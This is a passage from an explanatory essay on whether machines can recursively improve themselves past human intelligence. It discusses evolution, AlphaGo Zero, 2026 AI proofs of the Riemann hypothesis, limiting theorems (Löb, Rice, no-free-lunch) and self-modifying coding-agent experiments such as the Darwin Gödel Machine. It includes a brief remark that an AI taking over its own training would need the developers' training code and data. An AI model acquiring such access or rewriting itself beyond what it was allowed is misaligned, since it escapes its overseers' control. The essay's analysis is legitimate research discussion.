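Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on the second assumption, such as abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from our ancestors, and so did crows. The selection effect guarantees only that such abilities appeared in the human line. If they had required extraordinary luck, they should not have appeared elsewhere. This evidence covers only the evolution from simple nervous systems to clever animals. Nervous systems may themselves have been a fluke, and an octopus brain may work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence.

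The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Robin Hanson compared evolution to a person who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, when some of the locks would normally take far more than an hour. We hear only about the people who succeed. Among them, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and about as much time is left at the end. The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years. If intelligence had required seven such hard steps, only 21% of the planets where it evolved would have reached it as early as the Earth did, and the percentage would be lower with more steps. The same model suggests that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

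So luck weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence counts against many of the ways intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve, especially after nervous systems appeared. They also noted that the argument needs separate support for its premise that engineers can do what evolution did. Copying evolution directly is not a practical way to provide that support. They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10^16. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, but nobody could say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

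### Methods that can be extended

The argument from evolution, even if it succeeds, shows at most that people can build human-level AI. To go further, Chalmers relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children geniuses. Copying a brain in a computer has a similar drawback, since beyond a certain point a better copy is only more faithful to the original.

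Machine learning and artificial evolution seem to be methods that people could extend to produce more than human-level intelligence. Someone who creates a human-level system with a learning algorithm can improve the algorithm or let it learn for longer. Chalmers thinks that if human-level AI is possible, some extendible method can produce it. Even a method that cannot be extended, such as brain emulation, would probably help people find one that can.

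Chalmers grants that people might be able to create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. He finds this implausible because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the highest level human engineers could reach were also the level at which evolution happened to leave humans. The obvious explanation for such a coincidence would be that designers can put into a machine only what they themselves understand.

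### How training differs from design

Developers of modern AI choose a neural network's general structure, the material it will learn from, a learning rule and a measure of success. Unlike an engineer designing a bridge, they don't decide what each part is for. The network contains a very large number of adjustable values, which start out more or less random. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error and works out how a slight change to each value would affect it. It then adjusts all the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process a huge number of times.

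The trained network can do things that nobody wrote instructions for, and its developers often cannot explain how it does them. Training is Ashby's two-stage selection with a much better search. The training rule can detect tiny improvements, so the search does not have to find a complete answer by chance.

Training therefore undermines the claim that people must understand what makes a machine intelligent before they can build one. They need to understand only a method for producing intelligence, which is much less demanding. Evolution shows that such a method can work without any understanding.

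A machine's makers can still limit it by how they measure success. If they reward it only for giving the answers human experts give, it will gain nothing by being right where the experts are wrong. A measure that does not depend on human opinion removes this limit. People can also recognise many answers they could not have found, just as someone who cannot solve a jigsaw puzzle can see when it is complete. The serious difficulty comes with tasks where people can neither find a good answer nor tell it from a bad one.

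### AlphaGo Zero

In the board game Go, the rules decide who has won, so no expert is needed to measure success. DeepMind's first champion program, AlphaGo, started by learning from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself, at first making random moves.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network rated the possible moves and predicted the winner. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through possible continuations, which usually found a better move than the one the network had rated highest. After the games, the learning rule adjusted the network to bring its ratings closer to the search results and its predictions closer to the actual outcomes. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of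 AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky used Go as a counterexample in his MIRI reply to Chollet. People had studied the game for centuries and passed on what they learned through books and teaching. No individual, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented all of that knowledge and then beaten the best players. By Chollet's reasoning, a single machine should not have been able to either. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can infer the limits of machines from the limits of individual people. Anyone who thinks this inference fails for Go but holds for building AI has to explain the difference.

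Yudkowsky also answered Chollet's remark that exceptionally intelligent people do not have exceptional power over their circumstances. He argued that people all have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences between them show little about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets does not show that no human can walk on the Moon.

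AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the general rule that makers cannot build something better than themselves at a task that takes skill and judgement. But it did not rewrite its own learning rule, and Yudkowsky did not regard it as an AI that improves its own design. Go also differs from most intellectual work, because the program could easily play millions of games and every game ended with a definite result. A scientist may need years of experiments to find out whether a new theory is any good.

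### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics lies between Go and the rest of science. A mathematician has to invent concepts and find connections between distant subjects, which is much more open-ended than choosing a move. But a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check one written in a formal language such as Lean.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results by an AI model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of them came from a simple prompt. Two were different proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most prominent open question in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts have worked through this result, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

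The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it in terms of chance. Suppose that each whole number x above 1 had an independent probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this assumption by not much more than the square root of n. In its usual form, it says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The October result had shown that they are at most 3/8 from that line.

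On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a stronger statement, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code because attempts to produce a readable version had run to more than 250,000 pages.

Checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests, and the proof passed them all. Experts had already vetted the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the right theorem, and several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because, as Aaronson notes, past bugs in Lean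 have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. By his count, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction by then, but several without one had.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) separately checked the proof of the generalized version. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the roughly 1.5 million declarations the theorems rely on.

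A human proof of the Riemann Hypothesis almost arrived at the same time. Within hours of the announcement, Ravi Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) shared a draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been examining the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. According to Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the draft is 940 pages long, and readers using AI models reported problems in it that same day. If Masullo's approach can be repaired, people were able to prove the hypothesis without AI, although Claude and Alpöge did so first.

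Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student. He noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude proposed chaining together a certain construction about √X times to study prime numbers up to X, a step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to an important variant of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

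OpenAI's results needed much less help from experts, so it is hard to credit these systems' success to their human partners. No one involved had to understand a proof in full before the machine could find it. Alpöge said he was publishing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Rubinstein and three AI models produced a 265-page guide within two days, but it relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians will need years to distil the ideas.

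### From mathematics to intelligence in general

People have long built machines that beat them at particular tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any mathematician, but nobody takes this as a sign of superintelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom observed of chess programs, the methods behind such machines may be of little use for anything else.

Claude is a different case because it is a general-purpose model, which people also use to write, program and answer questions. The proof also needed much more than calculation. Quanta Magazine quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years, in all its branches. Few if any people know all of that well. These systems have therefore surpassed their makers in a broad and difficult field that many would have called a high point of human intelligence.

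The proof also depended on earlier human work, since Claude learned from what people had written and combined theories that generations of mathematicians had developed. Chollet was right that no mind achieves much from nothing, but this dependence did not limit Claude to the level of the people it learned from.

However, mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. Its problems are stated exactly, so a machine doesn't have to work out what the question is. It can make any number of attempts without waiting for an experiment, and a checker can reject the failures automatically. Developers can use the same checks in training. Choosing a business strategy, judging a legal argument and planning a long programme of research offer none of these advantages, and people often disagree afterwards about whether the choice was good. Progress is uneven even within mathematics. The day before the Riemann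 announcement, Quanta Magazine described a race to find unusual examples of elliptic curves, a type of equation, as a sign of AI's current limits.

The results of 2026 therefore show that a machine can be more capable than the people who made it, but they leave open whether people can build one that surpasses them at nearly all intellectual work. The ability that matters most for starting the loop is designing AI. Developers can test a new design by measuring how well the resulting system performs, which is somewhat like the automatic check that helped in mathematics. But this test is much slower and more expensive, because they have to build and train the system first.

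## Do mathematical theorems stop a machine from improving itself?

Some critics argue that even if people build a machine that can design AI, it could not make itself much more intelligent, because theorems of logic and computer science rule this out. These theorems apply to all programs, so cleverer designers could not get round them. The theorems are beyond dispute, but each argument also needs an assumption that connects its theorem to intelligence.

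### Can a program produce more information than it contains?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can print them.

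Now let a program run without any input. To reproduce its output after k steps, someone needs only the program, the number k and a fixed set of instructions for running the program for k steps. Writing k in binary takes about log k bits, so:

K(output after k steps) ≤ K(program) + log k + c

Here c is a constant that depends on neither the program nor k, and some definitions of K add a much smaller term. A machine that keeps rewriting itself without input is a program of this kind. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n. The paper infers that self-improvement could add very little knowledge in practice. A million generations would add about 20 bits, less than three letters of text.

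The inequality is correct, but the inference relies on treating the length of a description as a measure of ability. A few pages of code can contain the rules of chess and an instruction to search every possible continuation. With enough time, this program would print a table of the best move in every position. By the inequality, the table contains hardly more information than the code. But a player with the table would play perfectly, whereas a player with only the code would wait longer than the age of the universe for the first move. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time, and a machine can become more capable by using more computing time, as AlphaGo Zero did. Complexity can also increase without any gain in ability, as when random digits are added to a program.

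Another theorem, the data-processing inequality, does limit what an isolated machine can find out. If X is a fact about the world, Y is data about X, and Z is anything computed from Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Processing the data therefore cannot add information about X. For example, a machine cannot work out the melting point of a new alloy by thinking alone, unless the answer follows from physics it already has.

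*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies this to language models. A model that learns only to reproduce its own output does not improve, and it may get worse as errors accumulate and rare cases disappear. The paper argues that self-improvement needs a process that proposes changes and judges them by something other than their resemblance to the model's existing output. It describes this thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

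Proof checkers and the rules of Go are standards of this kind, although neither gives the machine new data about the world. In fields that depend on facts about the world, the machine needs observations. A gigabyte of incompressible measurements adds 8 billion bits, compared with the 20 bits from a million generations of isolated rewriting. The argument from algorithmic information therefore limits a superintelligence that receives no data, which hardly anyone proposes to build.

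*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) offers a more careful version of the argument. It grants that a fixed program can generate complexity without end. A simple program that prints every possible string will eventually print every possible discovery, but the difficulty is in selecting the discoveries from among the false and meaningless strings. The paper proves that a fixed, closed system cannot by itself follow a path on which every step adds information that its earlier history does not contain. This conclusion is close to what the theorem assumes, and much progress in mathematics adds no such information, since the theorems already follow from the axioms. The paper's solution is to connect the system to other agents, which supply information it could not have derived from its own past.

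### Can a machine prove that its successor is reliable?

The second argument begins with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Let S be a consistent formal system, with precise axioms and rules, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Gödel's second theorem is that S cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. Write Prov(A) for the statement that S can prove the sentence A. Then:

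If S proves "Prov(A) → A", then S proves A.

The formula Prov(A) → A means that if S can prove A, then A is true. Someone who trusts S would like to assert this for every A. By Löb's theorem, S can prove the formula only when it can already prove A. Gödel's result is the special case in which A is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains how this affects a machine that may act only on proof. The machine reasons within S and may perform some action once it has established A. To save time, it builds an assistant that also reasons within S and reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable in S, but to conclude that A is true, it would need Prov(A) → A, which it generally cannot prove. It must therefore get the proof from the assistant and check it line by line, even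 though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that a long proof exists but cannot write out the long one.

The simplest remedy is to let the machine act on Prov(A) as well as on A. Weaver shows that this is not always enough. A machine may prove that A(n) is provable for every number n, yet be unable to prove that A(n) holds for all n. For example, let A(n) mean that n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that every A(n) is provable, but proving that A(n) holds for all n would amount to proving its own consistency.

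Weaver therefore adds a notion weaker than truth, calling a sentence "assertible" if there is a perfect justification for it. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule for inferring that an assertible sentence is true. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the enlarged system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or proves that a false one is assertible. A machine allowed to act on assertible sentences could then use its assistant's results.

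In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to machines that build better machines. Suppose each machine must prove that creating its successor will achieve some goal. Since the successor will also act only on proof, the natural approach is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. The maker cannot prove this if the successor uses the same logic. It could prove it of a successor with a weaker logic, but then the logic would weaken with every generation. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

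Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were trying to make self-improvement safe, not arguing that it is impossible. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper with the same purpose, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, on how a machine could reason reliably about improved versions of itself. If the obstacle is real, it limits how certain a machine or its makers can be that a successor will behave as intended. It would stop a machine from improving itself only if the machine required that certainty before making any change.

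Logicians have also looked for other ways around it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two that remain consistent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski drops the requirement of proof and studies which properties persist through self-modification when an agent chooses whatever it expects to have the best results.

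### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment and the resources each operation uses. They also include a utility function, such as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

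The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now would bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches. The replacement may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it can keep searching, so the utility of not switching already includes the chance of finding something better later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that it is also better than waiting, which means the machine does not simply take the first small gain it finds. Schmidhuber calls such changes globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

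The guarantee limits which improvements the machine can make. Schmidhuber writes that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs would take too long to find. Replacing a sorting routine is relatively easy to justify, because the machine only has to prove that the new routine gives the same results in less time. A new proof searcher is much harder to justify, because its value depends on all the later changes it will approve. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the obvious argument for it, which is that those changes will be good because the new searcher will have proved them good.

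Schmidhuber is not worried by these limits because, he argues, people can't do much either when there is no proof that a change is useful. But people adopt many improvements that nobody can prove, such as new medicines, because trials support them. Proof would not remove the uncertainty either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a machine proving things about its environment must first assume how probable various observations are and how reliable its memory is. These assumptions are arbitrary, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

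### Can anyone tell in advance what a program will do?

A machine that stops relying on proof still needs a way to recognise a better successor. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to rule this out. Let φₚ be the function that program p computes, and let C be any set of computable functions that includes some but not all of them. Then no program can decide, for every p, whether φₚ belongs to C.

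For example, C could be the functions that sort a list correctly. For any program q, we can write a new program that runs q and then, if q stops, sorts its input. The new program sorts correctly exactly when q stops, so a checker that could determine whether each program sorts correctly could also determine whether each q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every q.

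Rice's theorem appears to rule out a general test for whether a program is more intelligent than its maker. A self-improving machine may still be able to tell whether the particular programs it considers are improvements, because the theorem only rules out a test that works for every program. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns performance averaged over all possible problems, it covers far more cases than any designer will meet. Programmers routinely prove that a given sorting routine works, and they write software in ways that make such proofs easier. A machine could do the same and reject any successor it cannot assess. It would reject some good ones, but it doesn't need to find them all.

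Rice's theorem also concerns everything a program would ever do. Testing works because running a program for a million steps shows what it does on a given input in that time. But a test covers only the cases in it, and a program that passes may fail on others. Test scores are also subject to sampling error. If an AI system solves 70% of 60 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points, so a gain of three or four tasks may be luck. A machine that relies on tests will therefore sometimes accept a change for the worse, though it can recover from many of these mistakes if it keeps its earlier versions. The loss of certainty is more serious for safety, because one undetected fault could matter a great deal.

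### Machines that test their own changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. It had one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The agent examined records of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The researchers tested the result on programming tasks. They stored every version that could still edit code, not just the best, and later versions could descend from any of them. The system usually chose parents with high scores and few offspring.

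After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. When the researchers let only the original agent write the modifications, progress soon tapered off, which is evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents. Keeping the old versions also helped, since two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

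The language model itself never changed, however, and the researchers regard it as the main limit on the system. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and they left open whether a longer one would have brought further gains. The improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

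The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is only weakly true. The scores that earlier systems used to choose which agents to modify correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with how well an agent's descendants eventually did. Wang and colleagues instead judged each agent by the combined results of its descendants so far, which raised the correlation to 0.63 on Polyglot and 0.78 on SWE-bench. Their best agent solved 56.7% of its SWE-bench tasks, a few points more than the best agents from two earlier methods, with much less computing time. They also proved that a machine that knew exactly how well an agent's best descendant would do could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such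 as repeatable tests and proofs that use no resources. Their own method estimates the best descendant's performance statistically.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave the agents better evidence to learn from. An agent could compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task, instead of studying one failure at a time. With 24 self-modifications, the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley method reached 73.3% from the same start, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much larger on 60 Polyglot tasks, where the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley method. The Polyglot agent also improved on two harder sets of software problems that it had not practised on, from 16.7% to 26.7% on one and from 41.7% to 55% on the other.

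A score of 93% leaves little room for improvement on that test, so it can't show whether the method is reaching its limit. It also doesn't show that the method is getting better, which an intelligence explosion requires. In their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a system can keep producing better agents through an update procedure that stays the same.

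Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested this by making the improvement procedure part of the code that an agent can rewrite. On the full Polyglot set, their agents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as that of the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which was built for coding. The new system also worked on other kinds of task. It learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and its final score was 0.71. The first agent scored zero, but only because it did not give its answers in the required format. When the researchers kept the improvement procedure fixed, the typical run stayed at zero.

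The most relevant result comes from grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task the agents had not practised. With 50 attempts, the original improvement procedure typically failed to produce a better grader. Procedures developed on paper review and robotics produced large gains, so their methods for improving agents were useful beyond the original tasks. Zhang, Zhao and their colleagues stress that this does not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to build on all stayed fixed.

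These experiments show that a program can improve itself without proof. They don't show how far this improvement can go, because in every case people supplied the tests and a language model that the system could not alter.

### An introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that today's systems lack the introspection they would need to keep improving without help. By introspection they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. They start from von Neumann's idea that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only simpler machines, and suggest that a system crosses a similar threshold for self-improvement when it becomes capable of introspection.

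It is mathematically possible to construct a program that runs a simulation of itself and can modify any part of itself. The construction relies on Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which says that for any computable procedure f that turns programs into other programs, there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e). A program can therefore obtain a complete copy of its own code and work on it, with no infinite regress of copies inside copies. Self-reference, which causes the trouble in Löb's theorem, makes complete self-modification possible here. There is also a proof that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, as Rice's theorem would lead one to expect.

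The claim that current language models fall below the threshold rests on separate evidence. When a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. They can report on some of their own states, but there is no evidence that they have access to a full description of themselves. The paper calls this "quasi-introspection". It presents the claim about the threshold as a judgement about the design of current models, which does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone, and gives no numerical measure of the threshold.

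Recursive self-improvement also probably does not require introspection. The plateaus may have a simpler explanation, since a model that revises its answers without feedback has no new information and no independent standard to judge them by. A machine can also build a successor instead of modifying itself, and people already train language models without a full description of how they work. An AI that took over this work would need the training code, data and test results, which its developers keep as ordinary files.

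## How much room is there above human intelligence?

A machine can become more intelligent than people only if more intelligent minds are possible, however well it can rewrite itself. One of Chalmers's structural obstacles is that humans may already be at or near the highest level of intelligence. Some critics deny that there is any scale on which one mind could be far above another. Others accept that there is such a scale but think a mind can gain each new ability only by losing some of another.

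### Is there a ladder to climb?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single quantity. People picture it as something like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end and geniuses near the loud end, so they can easily imagine a louder machine. If intelligence were a single quantity, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla, but they have no such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that every mind is a bundle of abilities and that human minds occupy one corner of a huge space of possible minds. He expects AI to fill more of this space with minds that beat people in many respects, but none that does everything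 better.

Strength is also a bundle of abilities, yet some people are clearly stronger than others. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother. This means that Tyson would beat her at lifting free weights, using a weight machine and many similar tests, and it doesn't require strength to have an essence. Likewise, a machine would be superintelligent if it beat people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Kelly's argument does make it hard to say how far above people a machine is when it beats them at some tasks and loses at others.

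*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* draws two practical lessons from rejecting the ladder view of intelligence. A very capable system will sometimes fail at tasks that people find obvious, and such failures alone do not show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. Excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, also does not show that a system has broad abilities.

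Kelly also asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He notes that temperature, space and speed all have limits, and infers that reason has one too. But a limit can be far off. The speed of light, for example, is about 24 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter. Whether people are close to the limit of intelligence depends on what sets it.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Chollet thought that a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, ruled out general intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI quotes Chollet's summary of the theorem, which is that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

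*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that if an algorithm does better on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on another. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version about learning, which says that all learners classify exactly 50% of unseen examples correctly when averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two categories.

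Three coin flips show why. Two of the eight possible sequences begin with two heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all eight sequences are equally likely, someone who has seen two heads can't predict the third flip better than chance, whatever rule they use. The same is true after a thousand heads. As *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out, assuming that all possibilities are equally likely already implies that past data is no evidence about new cases.

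Yudkowsky used a different coin to show how little this matters in a world with patterns. Suppose that the coin may be biased, and that at the start every degree of bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who uses the rule starts out knowing nothing about the coin and learns whatever bias it has.

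One way to score a predictor is to add log₂(1/p) bits each time something happens to which it gave probability p, so that lower scores are better. Someone who always predicts 50% scores 1,000 bits over 1,000 coin flips, however the coin lands. If it lands heads every time, Laplace's rule scores only about 10 bits. If the coin has a 73% chance of heads, the rule scores about 846 bits on average, four more than someone who knew the bias from the start. With a fair coin it scores about 1,004. Compared with always predicting 50%, the rule can therefore do about 990 bits better when there is an obvious pattern, and does only about four bits worse when there is none.

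The theorem still holds. Almost all possible sequences of 1,000 flips look random, and on most of those the rule does slightly worse than guessing. Its large gains come from a tiny fraction of sequences, but these include the kinds the real world often produces.

Yudkowsky uses the same example to explain how one mind can be more general than another. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only coins with that bias. Laplace's rule is more general because it suits a coin with any bias, but it cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person sees almost at once. Solomonoff induction is more general than a person. It takes into account every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to those that short programs can produce. No real computer can carry it out in full. The method shows that people are not the most general predictors mathematically possible,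 but it doesn't show how close a machine could get to that limit.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of problems if and only if every problem is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". Suppose each problem is to find the highest point on a map. If the set contains one map, it must also contain every map made by shuffling the heights among the locations. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because neighbouring points usually have similar heights, so it helps to walk uphill. Igel and Toussaint report that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

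Wolpert reasonably replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that saying real problems are not all equally likely doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. An algorithm that beats another under some assumptions about the world must lose to it under others. A learner therefore has to suit the world it is in, but a single learner might do well on a great many tasks in this world.

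Goldblum and colleagues found evidence that a flexible learner with a preference for simple explanations can work in many different fields. Real data tends to be highly compressible, whatever its subject, while random data is almost impossible to compress. At most one random string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. The researchers took tables about such things as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, even though the tables had no spatial structure. AI developers once built separate kinds of system for images and language, but they now use much the same architecture for both.

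*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* asks whether generalising might be very hard in practice, a worry that the arguments above don't resolve. It dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting, because nobody needs a mind that does well in every conceivable environment. No theorem shows that generalising is very hard in practice. Institutions and people with computers are more general than individuals, but they also have blind spots. The success of general-purpose models counts against the strongest form of the worry, but each further extension of their range could still be harder than the last.

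### If human minds are specialised

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that "general" is the wrong goal for AI. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so they expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. They also deny that human intelligence is general, and argue that it only seems so because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has objected, much as Deutsch would, that brains can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and his colleagues reply that real brains have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a small fraction of possible problems.

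One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. Writing a program that plays far better than Carlsen is not particularly hard. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. So although they reject general intelligence, they expect AI to exceed humans at everything important that humans do.

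If natural selection fitted human brains for survival, people are probably closest to the limit at tasks their ancestors had to do well, such as walking, grasping objects and reading faces. Engineers have also found these tasks surprisingly hard to automate. This evolutionary history may make it harder for people to build a superintelligence, but it also suggests that there is more room above them in mathematics and AI design, which natural selection never rewarded.

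### Does every mental gain have a cost?

Hoel treats the theorem as one instance of a broader principle that covers evolution, engineering and thought. Nobody could design an organism fitter than every existing species in every environment. It would have to tolerate more heat and reproduce faster than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. In the same way, he argues, adapting a brain or a neural network to one task handicaps it at others. No single mind could play perfect Go, move with agility, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers, and specialists would outcompete any mind that tried. Hoel first published this argument in 2017. He has since acknowledged that single AI systems do well at many tasks, and he now expects human-level AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

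Psychologists have found trade-offs of this kind in people. If a small chemical change could improve memory or attention without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, has improved test performance among people with lower IQs but not among those with higher ones. Amphetamines have raised the scores of weak performers on a word-association test and lowered those of strong performers. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man whose memory had no apparent limit, but who found faces hard to remember because he noticed every change of expression.

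Some trade-offs come from the task itself. Suppose t seconds of work on something bring a reward of 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then levels off, and switching to something else takes five seconds. A person gets the highest average reward per second by switching after about three seconds. A drug that made them concentrate for ten seconds would lower that average. A machine with limited time faces the same choice, and no design can remove it. But the trade-off only determines how a mind should divide its time, so a faster machine would still get more done per second.

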